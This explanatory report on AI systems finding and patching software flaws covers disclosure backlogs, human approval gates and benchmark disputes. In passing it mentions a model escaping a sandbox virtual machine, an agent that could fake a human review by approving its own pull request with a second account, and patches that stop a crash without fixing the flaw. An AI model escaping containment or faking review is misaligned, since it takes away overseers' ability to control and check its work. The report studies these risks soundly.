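The program first builds the software with AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks on how software uses memory. Suppose an image viewer sets aside 64 bytes for a picture's title, and a malicious file contains a 70-byte title. An ordinary build may write the extra six bytes over other data and keep running. The AddressSanitizer build stops when the title runs past its 64 bytes and prints a crash log with the error type, the line of code and the chain of functions that led there. The program can then run the same file on a fresh copy. If the software crashes again at the same line, the failure is not a fabrication by the language model and is very unlikely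 to be an accident.

Flaws that don't corrupt memory need a different test. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), written by the maintainer of the program-analysis toolkit radare2, includes a report about a safety mode that failed to stop patch files from running shell commands. The report came with a malicious patch file and a reproducer, so anyone could check whether the command ran.

Evidence such as a working exploit replaces the part of triage that establishes whether anything goes wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, says in Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that an engineer can verify a report that includes one right away. He called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling", but now rates Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, as highly as people's reports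 and sometimes higher.

A crash alone doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, whether the project ever promised to withstand such input, or whether somebody has already reported the bug. Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, lists these among the questions that maintainers can answer in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers hadn't yet rated most findings, so the gap may differ for those.

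Results were worse for the data-transfer tool curl than for OpenSSL. Garrity recounts that Mythos produced five findings, which curl's maintainers classified as one confirmed vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why some projects still want a person to review findings first.

### The OSS Scanner

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic launched the OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects willing to receive reports that the company describes as "fully model-generated, without human review or triage" (quoted in Cornelißen, *OSS Scanner*, 2026). It launched the service because of a review backlog. By then, Anthropic had reviewed by hand only about 6,000 of its over 29,000 candidate flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

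A project's core maintainers must apply to join, and Anthropic decides case by case, favoring established projects that matter to infrastructure and user security. Maintainers can specify what to test, which inputs to treat as malicious and how to rate severity. They can also pause the reports or leave. Pogorelec reports that unchecked findings have no publication deadline, though a 90-day period may begin if Anthropic later validates one.

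This puts reporting at L3. The maintainers agree in advance to receive a stream of reports and set some limits on it, and nobody approves individual reports before they go out. Unlike the Microsoft Defender customers whose default changed in 2021, maintainers have to ask for the change themselves.

Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission, assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity that an early version of the scanner had made in 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. A human check would have removed the other 12, or about one in eight. Eleven of those were real but duplicated a known issue or another finding, and one was invalid.

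Those are good results, but the sample contained only serious findings. In May, Mythos Preview rated nearly three-quarters of its findings medium or low severity, and mistakes may be more common among those. Duplicates have also been a bigger problem than the sample suggests. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings. A program could probably catch some of these duplicates before reporting them, with no person involved.

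Cornelißen argues that the scanner solves Anthropic's own problem, but that whether it solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have. Anthropic partly concedes this in *OSS Scanner*, saying that the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and that many projects are overwhelmed.

In their pilot, Codename MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft checked AI findings before reporting them. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. This leaves maintainers with much less to read, but someone else has to sort the findings, and some of those left out may be real flaws.

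### Mozilla and radare2

Mozilla could assign a large staff to its findings. Firefox 150, released on April 21, 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The work took over 100 developers and roughly two months, according to pancake, who cites Mozilla's own accounts. That is fewer than three fixes per developer. The two months start in February, when Mozilla began its AI-assisted security work, so they probably include time spent on flaws that earlier models found. Mozilla was testing its own browser, so its developers could investigate a finding, write the fix and ship it without waiting for another organization.

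Radare2 has over a million lines of code and is mostly the work of one person, pancake, who maintains it as a hobby. As soon as Anthropic announced the OSS Scanner, pancake had a coding agent fill in the application. Two weeks later, 372 reports arrived by email, with crash logs and reproducers. Pancake tested them and found no false positives.

This is far better than curl's result, though it is only one maintainer's verdict on one batch. One reason may be that people use radare2 to inspect suspicious files, so a crash on a malicious file is usually a real security problem.

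The project's security guidelines call for fixing and publicly disclosing any known vulnerability in less than 24 hours. NowSecure, pancake's employer, agreed to set aside a couple of weeks for the work. With help from AI coding agents, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. That is very fast for one person, but more than 170 flaws remained open long past the 24-hour target.

The reports included proposed patches, which pancake often had to rework. Some patches fixed a symptom but not the cause, and others overlooked design decisions or missed similar bugs in nearby code. pancake put each report in its own folder and kept a list of what remained. The agents then ran in a loop, investigating a finding, fixing it, reviewing the fix and searching for the same mistake elsewhere.

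Following up one report could uncover four more bugs, and the original 372 reports grew into roughly 1,500 findings. These included duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign, and pancake checked every new finding by hand. Each confirmed flaw also needed an advisory, a public notice describing the flaw and the versions it affects. There were so many advisories that pancake wrote a separate program to help prepare them.

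Sending the reports more slowly would have made the 24-hour rule easier to keep. At about 50 fixes a day, pancake could have handled 40 new reports a day on time, at least for a while. But Anthropic would then have known about most of the flaws for days before telling the only person able to fix them. Slower reporting makes users safer only if the maintainer works better under less pressure.

### More flaws than fixes

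*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a report in The Register that the number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for all of 2025. *Handling Your First GHSA*, published by Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, gives a count of 88,601 through October 29, up 125.3% from the same period of 2025. Both sources show that disclosures more than doubled, but they probably use different counting rules. Otherwise, disclosures would have had to jump from an average of about 290 a day through October 29 to about 760 a day afterward.

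Anthropic's open-source program directly accounts for very little of this. By November 2 it had led to 230 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. That figure excludes discoveries by Anthropic's partners and by the many other researchers who now use AI.

Far more of the program's findings are waiting than have led to a fix. The May totals for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which quoted the dashboard at the time.

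| Anthropic's open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share has doubled, but seven in eight reported flaws still had no known patch in November. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic says it probably misses fixes that projects release without an advisory. But a flaw counts as patched in this table once the project has released a fix, even though many users may not have installed it.

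Outsiders have had trouble checking these figures. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later confirm that the details have not changed.

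That doesn't help with the totals, however. In September the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but Garrity could find only 202 in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Garrity also doubted that such a high share of the findings were real flaws, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This objection is weaker, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the bug was already known or when an edit gives the finding a new fingerprint.

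The longer a finding waits in the queue, the more likely it is that somebody else, possibly an attacker, will discover the flaw. Garrity found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Disclosing flaws can be slower than writing patches for them. Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, had collected more than 40,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches with its Athena system. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the company says the bottleneck was always disclosing fixes responsibly, not generating them. For its first batch it chose about 50 low-risk flaws that projects had already fixed in their newest versions, partly to find out what would go wrong before it released thousands more.

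Many maintainers used to complain about worthless AI submissions, but curl's lead developer now describes a flood of high-quality reports from researchers who use AI well (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). Good reports still take time to handle, and Alpha-Omega points out that the people who do this in open-source projects are mostly unpaid volunteers. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

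Anthropic has promised to pace its reports, and in August its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. According to TNW (2026), the fund consists of credits, and its grants will support patching, automated scanning and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Credits can pay for a model to draft fixes, but they are less useful to volunteers who lack the time to review those fixes.

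Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, said in November that the flood of AI-prompted patches might have peaked, according to another Register report that Hendrix and Faler list.

Anthropic nonetheless aims to shorten its deadline for sharing details of a flaw, which is currently 90 days. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, the deadline would be 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The argument for shorter deadlines is that other companies will soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and attackers may get to use them. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which would fit within the new limit. But that average presumably leaves out unpatched flaws, which at the time made up 455 of the 530 serious ones it had reported.

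## Google's CodeMender and OpenAI's Daybreak: who accepts a machine-written fix

Google and OpenAI both offer AI agents that find flaws and write fixes. With both, a person still decides whether a fix becomes part of the software. But customers can switch off some earlier confirmations, and Google describes one of its own reviews as temporary.

### CodeMender, from research project to product

Google DeepMind announced its patching agent, CodeMender, in October 2025. Open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes over the previous six months, according to *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025). Popa and Flynn wrote that Google researchers "currently" reviewed every patch before submission, because mistakes in security code could be harmful. A project maintainer then decided whether to merge it. Popa and Flynn hoped to release CodeMender to all developers later.

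Google released CodeMender to cloud customers as a managed product, in preview, on July 21, 2026. The customer's own developers now review its fixes. Google's staff probably couldn't review them, because Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* promises that no Google engineer can read customers' code.

CodeMender's language model runs in Google's cloud and controls a program that reads files, compiles code and runs tests on the customer's machine. CodeMender first scans the code for flaws or imports a list from another scanner. To verify a flaw, it writes an exploit and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the customer controls.

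CodeMender then looks for the root cause. In one of Popa and Flynn's examples, the crash report showed a program writing past the end of a block of memory, but the actual mistake was in how it tracked nested XML elements. The final patch changed only a few lines.

According to Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*, the agent tests a patch by rebuilding the program in the sandbox, running its tests and retrying the exploit. The systems in DARPA's contest tested patches in much the same way. A language model also checks whether the program still behaves as intended. In the 2025 version, the agent revised its patch if the model found a problem. The developer then gets a diff, a line-by-line list of what the patch adds and removes.

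### Which approvals a customer can switch off

Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) write in *Now in preview* that "developers remain in full control" because they must review and approve a patch before anyone commits it to the repository, which stores the project's code and history. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* presents it as a strict rule that CodeMender never applies patches to the repository automatically or pushes code to production.

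At earlier steps, CodeMender also asks for approval by default before it changes a file in the developer's working copy, and usually before it runs a command. But a developer can approve everything in advance for one run by adding "-y" to the command, or turn the prompts off permanently. Google Cloud's *Install and configure the CLI* recommends turning off the file-change prompt only in automated pipelines or disposable, isolated environments.

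If the prompts are on and nobody can answer, CodeMender doesn't act. A settings file inside a shared repository can switch the prompts on but not off, so downloading somebody else's code can't quietly remove a developer's own safeguards.

Changing working files is therefore L2 by default and L3 with the prompts off. Committing the changes is L1, because the developer does it.

Even if Google promises that CodeMender won't commit a patch by itself, customers can still accept patches without reading them. CodeMender also runs in automated pipelines, where a customer could add a script that commits whatever the agent writes. This would remove the human approval step without any change to Google's product.

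Unless users opt out, Google collects data on whether they run CodeMender with "-y", which skips the prompts. These data would show how many developers keep the prompts. Customers may find it harder to check whether their own staff do. When the preview began, Google was still planning to add audit logs, according to *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026).

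Turning off the prompts also makes the sandbox more important. The built-in sandbox blocks internet access and hides common login credentials by default, but Google says a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, is safer. Even a virtual machine may not contain the strongest models. Trail of Bits asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from one used to contain agents, and it did so three times.

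### CodeMender's patches for open-source projects

In July 2026 Google also connected CodeMender to its OSS-Fuzz service. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, CodeMender can write a fix, which Google attaches to the report. Projects already using OSS-Fuzz get these patches unless they opt out, whereas maintainers must apply to join Anthropic's OSS Scanner.

Google engineers review each patch first, but only "as a temporary measure during this beta phase", according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026). If Google ends that review, the maintainer may be the first person to read a patch. The maintainer would still decide whether to merge it, but volunteers would do more of the work of catching mistakes.

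Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches take up more of maintainers' time than they save. Google therefore checks each project's rules and sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code. The automatic tests should also filter out some bad patches. Whether the tests can replace Google's reviewers depends on how many wrong patches pass them. Google could measure this during the beta by counting the patches its engineers reject, and publish the result.

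### From Aardvark to Daybreak

OpenAI announced its own agent, Aardvark, in October 2025 and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. It is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity program.

Aardvark first wrote a threat model for a project, then searched the existing code and each new change for flaws. It tried to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then wrote a patch, which Aardvark scanned and attached to the finding for what OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* calls "human review and efficient, one-click patching". A reviewer could approve the patch with that click without checking whether it was correct.

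Under its new name, the agent still doesn't modify customers' code automatically, according to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*. It proposes a patch, which the customer can turn into a request to merge. OpenAI recommends the team's normal review and a check by OpenAI's AI code reviewer. The AI reviewer may catch some mistakes, but Ghanem's objection to closely related checkers applies, since both tools come from OpenAI and may share blind spots.

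Where possible, Codex Security also writes a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. If it can't safely create a reliable test, it records what remains unproven so the reviewer knows what to check more closely. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* says the decision to apply a change "still belongs to an engineer".

OpenAI is less cautious than Google about scanning. Scans on a developer's computer run with the developer's permissions and don't pause for approval, so OpenAI advises removing unrelated credentials first. Google's agent requests approval before running commands unless it is scanning inside its default sandbox, where it can't change the project or reach the internet.

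OpenAI has used its agents most heavily on its own systems. In an emergency effort described in September 2026, more than 250 people worked across over 100 service areas, and Codex wrote all the patches. The company started with small batches and human review, then removed manual steps as the results improved. It made separate decisions about how much work the agents could do and what they could change.

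OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of the fixes, according to its paper *The defender's window is closing*. The rate is low, but a rollback happens only when somebody notices a problem, and a patch that leaves a flaw partly open may cause no visible trouble.

OpenAI says people review "consequential changes", which leaves some doubt about whether they review other changes. Its description of the patching workflow is clearer, with human review and authorized deployment coming before the final check of a fix.

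OpenAI has since turned this approach into a product, Daybreak Defense Factory. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d'IA pour traquer les failles* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented it on November 12, 2026, as a way to prepare fixes faster. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* advertises going from findings to fixes "at the push of a button". The same page describes fixes that the customer's team can review, so the button seems to start the work without merging the result.

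### Patch the Planet

In June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects fix flaws. Maintainers apply to join, then agree with the engineers on what the project needs, such as patches, checks of suspected flaws or better testing. A Trail of Bits engineer then works on the project for a week. The maintainers also get six months of ChatGPT Pro, credits for OpenAI's models and conditional access to Codex Security.

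Trail of Bits engineers manually review every security finding before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the failure, remove duplicates and correct the severity rating. They also develop and submit the patches, following each project's preferences. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says the maintainers decide which patches to deploy and how to disclose the flaws.

Some maintainers would rather write the fixes themselves. After Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking library, its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the company's engineers opened 64 requests to merge changes across 19 projects in the first week, and maintainers had already accepted 37. Some of these added tests or made ordinary improvements that maintainers had been meaning to make, rather than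 fixing security flaws.

By early November the program covered 72 codebases and had reported 2,055 issues. Trail of Bits counted 679 patches, of which maintainers had merged 472 (70%) and 207 were still open. Since these add up to 679, either maintainers had refused none or the count leaves refusals out. The 70% acceptance rate may be too high if refusals are missing, or too low if maintainers later accept many of the open patches.

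Another 1,376 issues had no patch yet, more than six times as many as were awaiting a maintainer's decision. Removing the maintainers' approval would therefore not have helped with most of the backlog.

Maintainers quoted on the program's website are enthusiastic. One says the patches worked and needed only minor tweaks, and another expects to need some time to get through all the findings. Trail of Bits presumably chose favorable comments, but the comments are consistent with its decision to have engineers check the models' work first.

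### The pull request as an approval gate

Most of these patches reach a project as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into its code. Suppose an agent finds that a photo-sharing site lets any user delete anyone's albums. The agent makes a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and adds a check that the user owns the album. The pull request shows the new lines next to the old ones. The site's tests run automatically, and a developer can comment, ask for changes, merge the branch or close the request.

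In August 2026 the software company Harness launched a set of AI security agents. One searches for flaws and another picks out those attackers could exploit. A third drafts and validates a fix, then opens a pull request for a developer to approve, according to SC Media's *Harness launches AI agents to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026). A fourth watches for newly disclosed flaws and aims to provide a validated fix within minutes.

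Pull requests are a convenient way to approve machine-written fixes because developers already used them to review each other's work. A company that adds an AI agent doesn't have to invent an approval process or train anyone to use it. It also gets a record of who proposed a change, what the reviewers said and who merged it. Rejecting a patch takes only the time spent reading it.

A public pull request that fixes a serious flaw also shows attackers where the flaw is before users can install the fix. OpenAI warns that security findings posted on a pull request are visible to everyone who can see the request. Several projects in Patch the Planet take reports through private channels instead, including private copies of their code.

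Whether a person must approve a fix also depends on the project's settings. A project can require approval from one or more people before a merge, but it can also let an account merge its own changes. If an agent opened a pull request, approved it with a second account and merged it, the record would show a review even though no person had carried one out.

The programs differ in whether anyone reads a patch before it reaches the people who decide on it:

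| Program | Review before the patch arrives | Who accepts the patch |
|---|---|---|
| CodeMender as a research project, 2025 | Google researchers | Open-source maintainers |
| CodeMender as a product | Automatic checks only | The customer's developers |
| CodeMender through OSS-Fuzz | Google engineers, for now | Open-source maintainers |
| Codex Security | Automatic checks only | The customer's developers |
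| Patch the Planet | Trail of Bits engineers | Open-source maintainers |
| Harness agents | Automatic checks only | The customer's developers |

### Automatic merging

Clear cases of AI-written security fixes going into a project without human approval are hard to find. Agents at the financial technology company Ramp found, validated and patched about 100 issues in six days. The web address of Ramp's own account includes the words "patched with 0 humans", but OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, which uses Ramp as an example, says that humans review the pull requests, so the merge was still at L2.

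When Chainguard patches open-source packages that have no official fix, "there's no maintainer review to fall back on," according to its *This Shit is Hard*. Chainguard writes an exploit test before the patch, so that the patch can't influence the test's design. The test must succeed against the original software and fail against the patched version. Chainguard also has to show that nothing else broke. Its own engineers may still approve the result.

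Automatic merging is more common for a simpler kind of security fix. GitHub's Dependabot opens pull requests that move a project from a vulnerable version of a library to a fixed one, and projects can set these to merge once their tests pass, which puts the merge at L3. Dependabot doesn't write the fix. The library's maintainers have already accepted and released it, so the remaining risk is mainly that the new version doesn't work with the project's own code, which tests are fairly good at detecting.

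### Whether human review can keep up

The vendors keep human review partly because their models still make mistakes. OpenAI says frontier models produce many false positives and that the value of Trail of Bits' manual checks is hard to overstate. Maintainers also have a right to decide what goes into their projects, and they know about undocumented design decisions. The vendors may have a commercial reason too, since a customer who approved a bad patch is less likely to blame the company that supplied it.

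The same vendors make some of the strongest arguments that review won't scale. OpenAI warns that fleets of agents could exploit flaws long before a human-in-the-loop response can find and patch them. In March 2026, its *Codex Security* announcement said that coding agents were speeding up software production and making security review an increasingly critical bottleneck. Schneier argues more broadly that people built today's systems for human speeds of thought, and that the flood of AI-discovered flaws is an early sign of the strain.

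Suppose a company takes 20 days to fix a flaw, including one day waiting for a reviewer. If agents cut the other 19 days to an hour, the company fixes flaws almost 20 times faster without changing the approval step, but waiting for the reviewer then takes up 96% of the remaining time. Harness wants to cut the time from discovery to a deployed fix from weeks to hours, and a pull request left unread overnight would be enough to miss that target.

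More reviewers would shorten the wait, and companies can pay for them. The human check in Zhang and colleagues' experiment covered 53 patches in a week. At that pace, one person could review all 679 Patch the Planet patches in about three months. OpenAI could pay for that work, but it is a lot to ask of volunteers, who already receive AI-generated fixes that Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* describes as mostly useless.

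Merging patches faster may not be enough. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, points out that nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a codebase contains. A team could approve every patch within minutes and still not know whether it had fixed most of the flaws.

Developers can get more out of each review by changing code so that a whole class of flaws becomes harmless. Google used CodeMender to do this in parts of libwebp, an image library with a flaw that attackers had used to break into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. The agent added annotations that make the compiler insert memory bounds checks. According to Popa and Flynn, these checks would have made that flaw unexploitable, along with most other buffer overflows in the annotated code. A person still has to review the annotations, but they also protect against overflows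 that nobody has found yet.

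## How often AI-written patches are right

Whether a person needs to approve every machine-written patch depends largely on how often the patches are wrong. Success rates published in 2026 range from 26% to over 97%. The studies tested different models and flaws, but much of the spread comes from what researchers count as a success. Some accept any patch that stops a known attack, while others also require the patch to remove the flaw and leave the rest of the program working as before.

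### The 1Password study

The 26% figure comes from the password manager company 1Password. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, August 2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser and the Exim mail server.

The six flaws were deliberately chosen as hard cases, and the official fix for each changed several files, functions or code paths. All six became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Hoodlet said in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that tests on older flaws overstate the models' ability, because the models may have memorized the solution.

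The models worked in three modes: they wrote a patch in a single pass, could revise it with feedback from a validator, or explored the code freely. For each flaw, the researchers wrote nine prompts that differed in tone, instructions and how accurately they described the problem. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination of mode and prompt, producing 540 patches per flaw from each model, or 6,480 in all. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

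A patch counted as successful if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and made no erroneous change to the program's behavior. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the remaining 6,080 patches:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw without erroneous changes | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
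| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most patches in the last group failed to close the flaw. *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (山下, 2026) reports that 51.5% of all patches left the original flaw open and 4.5% added a new one. About 2% must therefore have done both.

Each attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, including automatic validation. If each model succeeded 26% of the time, a successful patch would cost about $8 with ChatGPT and $11 with Claude. These amounts don't cover the work someone still has to do to identify the successful patches.

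### A flaw in Spring AI

One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a Java toolkit for building applications on language models. The flaw let an attacker without an account run code on the server, and had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It involved an expression evaluator, a component that computes the result of a short formula given as text.

Suppose a company uses such an evaluator to let staff search documents by department. When someone enters "sales", the application builds the formula `department == 'sales'` and passes it to the evaluator, which can run commands as well as compare values. An attacker enters a department name containing a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and puts a command after it. The evaluator then runs the command.

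Both models often responded by escaping selected characters, which means marking them so that the evaluator treats them as ordinary text. In the example, the quotation mark becomes part of the department's name and the attack fails. But the evaluator can still run commands, so the application is safe only if the patch escapes every dangerous character everywhere user text enters a formula. If users can also choose which field to search, and field names are not in quotation marks, an attacker may not need a quotation mark.

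A correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that can't run commands. It then matters much less what an attacker types.

1Password found this kind of fragility in more than a third of the patches it had counted as closing a flaw. Fewer than 31% of all patches therefore both closed the flaw and removed the danger behind it, even counting those that changed the program's behavior. One such change was to reject valid input along with malicious input. In the document search, a patch that refused all punctuation would stop the attack but also prevent anyone from searching for "R&D".

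### How reliable the grades are

Each patch got one grade from a fresh copy of the model that wrote it and another from the other company's model, and the researchers averaged the two. The automatic grades matched the researchers' own reviews only 65.9% of the time.

That figure appears deep in the paper, and flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* criticizes 1Password for publicizing the results without it. The critique also describes a failure on the Linux flaw known as Copy Fail. The kernel developers' first official fix contained a small counting error, which they corrected in their next change. The graders used the first fix as their model answer. Of 783 AI-written patches, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in 24 of them.

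Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches with a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8%. The graders also accepted many Chrome patches that had moved the flaw to another part of the code. Correcting both mistakes would lower the 26%. But the graders may also have rejected good patches elsewhere, and the 65.9% doesn't show which kind of mistake was more common.

flyingpenguin calls the study disinformation, which is hard to square with the researchers' having published these problems themselves. But the critique also makes a fair point about comparison, since the study has no success rate for human developers on the same six flaws. The kernel developers' own first attempt at Copy Fail would not have passed a strict review either.

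### Trail of Bits' reply

Naik replied for Trail of Bits on September 15, 2026, in *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* summarizes the main objections. Some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix, some prohibited testing, and the researchers left the models' reasoning at the default setting when a higher one was available. After excluding patches that seemed to draw on the official fix, Naik found that 2,634 of 3,067 (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw.

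The 86% is compatible with the 26% because Naik used a much easier test, counting any patch that blocks the supplied exploit. A Spring AI patch that escapes the right quotation mark passes that test even if another input still gets through. To count toward the 26%, the patch must block every known attack route and leave legitimate searches alone. Naik acknowledges that 86% is far too generous as a measure of repair.

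In 1Password's results, 51.5% of patches left the original flaw open, so 48.5% closed it, including those that changed the program's behavior or added a new flaw. The gap between 48.5% and 86% is presumably mostly patches that stop the supplied exploit but miss another route to the flaw. It can't be measured exactly, because Naik's 3,067 patches are only about half of the 6,080 that 1Password analyzed.

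Bug reports often misdiagnose a problem, so it is useful to test how models respond to wrong instructions. 山下 reports that clean fixes fell from 24.7% with no guidance to 7.4% when the prompt proposed a plausible but wrong fix. The models sometimes followed the prompt even after their own tools had returned evidence against it. But averaging such prompts into a headline figure mixes a model's ability to repair code with its tendency to question instructions.

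1Password revised its account on October 26, without Hoodlet's involvement. It kept the 26% figure but said it had modeled plausible constraints on developers, such as default settings, cost limits and mistaken guidance, which may have limited what the tools could produce. The paper's new title refers to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", while the old one referred to vulnerability patches in general.

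The revised account also says that clean fixes rose to just 31% when the models received only correct information. If so, bad guidance explains little of the low success rate. The 31% figure is in some doubt, however, because flyingpenguin cites the original paper for a 65.0% fix rate with correct guidance. The two figures may count different prompts or different kinds of fix.

The effect of the other constraints is still unknown. Google's CodeMender tests its patches, so results from prompts that banned testing are weak evidence of how often its patches are right. 1Password says stronger verification is the next thing to study.

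Both sides have a stake in the argument. Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, and the 1Password paper includes a case study that criticizes two of that program's patches. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper's three authors had all come to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain also used to work. Hussain mostly criticizes the paper's scholarship, because it claims that very little prior work existed and omits relevant research such as Meta's AutoPatchBench.

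### How a patch stops a crash without fixing the flaw

Academic researchers who didn't rely on models as graders have found the same gap between stopping an attack and repairing a program. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains this gap with a flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language.

The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. When a program calls a function with 14 or fewer arguments, the compiler passes them one by one. With 15 or more, it packs them into a single list. Because of a wrong number in one of its checks, the compiler sometimes passed 15 arguments without packing them. Since there were 15, the virtual machine treated the first one, an ordinary value, as the packed list. It then read memory that it shouldn't have, and crashed.

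The developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, to confirm that the first item was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still made the mistake, and other functions that read arguments had no such check and could still crash. Worse, if the first argument was itself a list, the check passed and the program silently used that list's contents in place of its real arguments.

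A crash report can lead an AI system to patch the wrong function, because the chain of functions in the report may not include the one with the original mistake. Shen and colleagues studied 92 flaws that developers had fixed outside that chain. OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, still edited a function on the chain in 64% of its patches.

They then built a benchmark of 213 flaws of this kind in C and C++ programs. About a quarter of agents' patches on an earlier benchmark had closely resembled the developers' own, raising the concern that agents were reproducing fixes they remembered. To prevent this, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code.

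The researchers tested 11 agents, including the top three systems from DARPA's contest. The three highest-scoring agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. When the researchers tried more crashing inputs, generated by fuzzing, the rate fell to between 75% and 82%. It dropped to roughly half when the patched program also had to handle harmless inputs correctly. None of the agents solved 67 of the tasks, and a bigger budget didn't help.

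These flaws were deliberately difficult. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used a broader set of 112 historical bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. When developers fix a bug, they often add a test of how the program should behave afterwards. The researchers collected these tests and ran them on the AI-written patches.

One bug was in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the numbers or letters between two endpoints. PHP numbers its value types, with 5 for a decimal, 6 for a string (text) and 7 for an array. The function added the endpoints' type numbers and treated both endpoints as strings if the total was at least 12. A decimal and a string make 11, so the function correctly treated them as numbers. But a decimal and an array make 12, the same as two strings, so the function tried to read the array as text and crashed.

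The PHP developers replaced the addition with a proper check of the types. A more defensive patch adds a check where the crash occurred and raises an error unless both endpoints are strings. In the researchers' comparison, both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, and only the developers' new test distinguishes them. The defensive patch also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept.

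With Claude Opus 4.7, the agent's patches stopped the crash in 90.2% of the 112 cases and passed the developers' tests in 60.7%. Of the 101 patches that stopped the crash, 33 (about 33%) failed those tests. That rate is a little lower than in the AIxCC study, where experts rejected 38% to 46% of the simpler agents' patches that had passed the automatic checks.

| Patches | Stopped the supplied attack or crash | Passed the strictest check |
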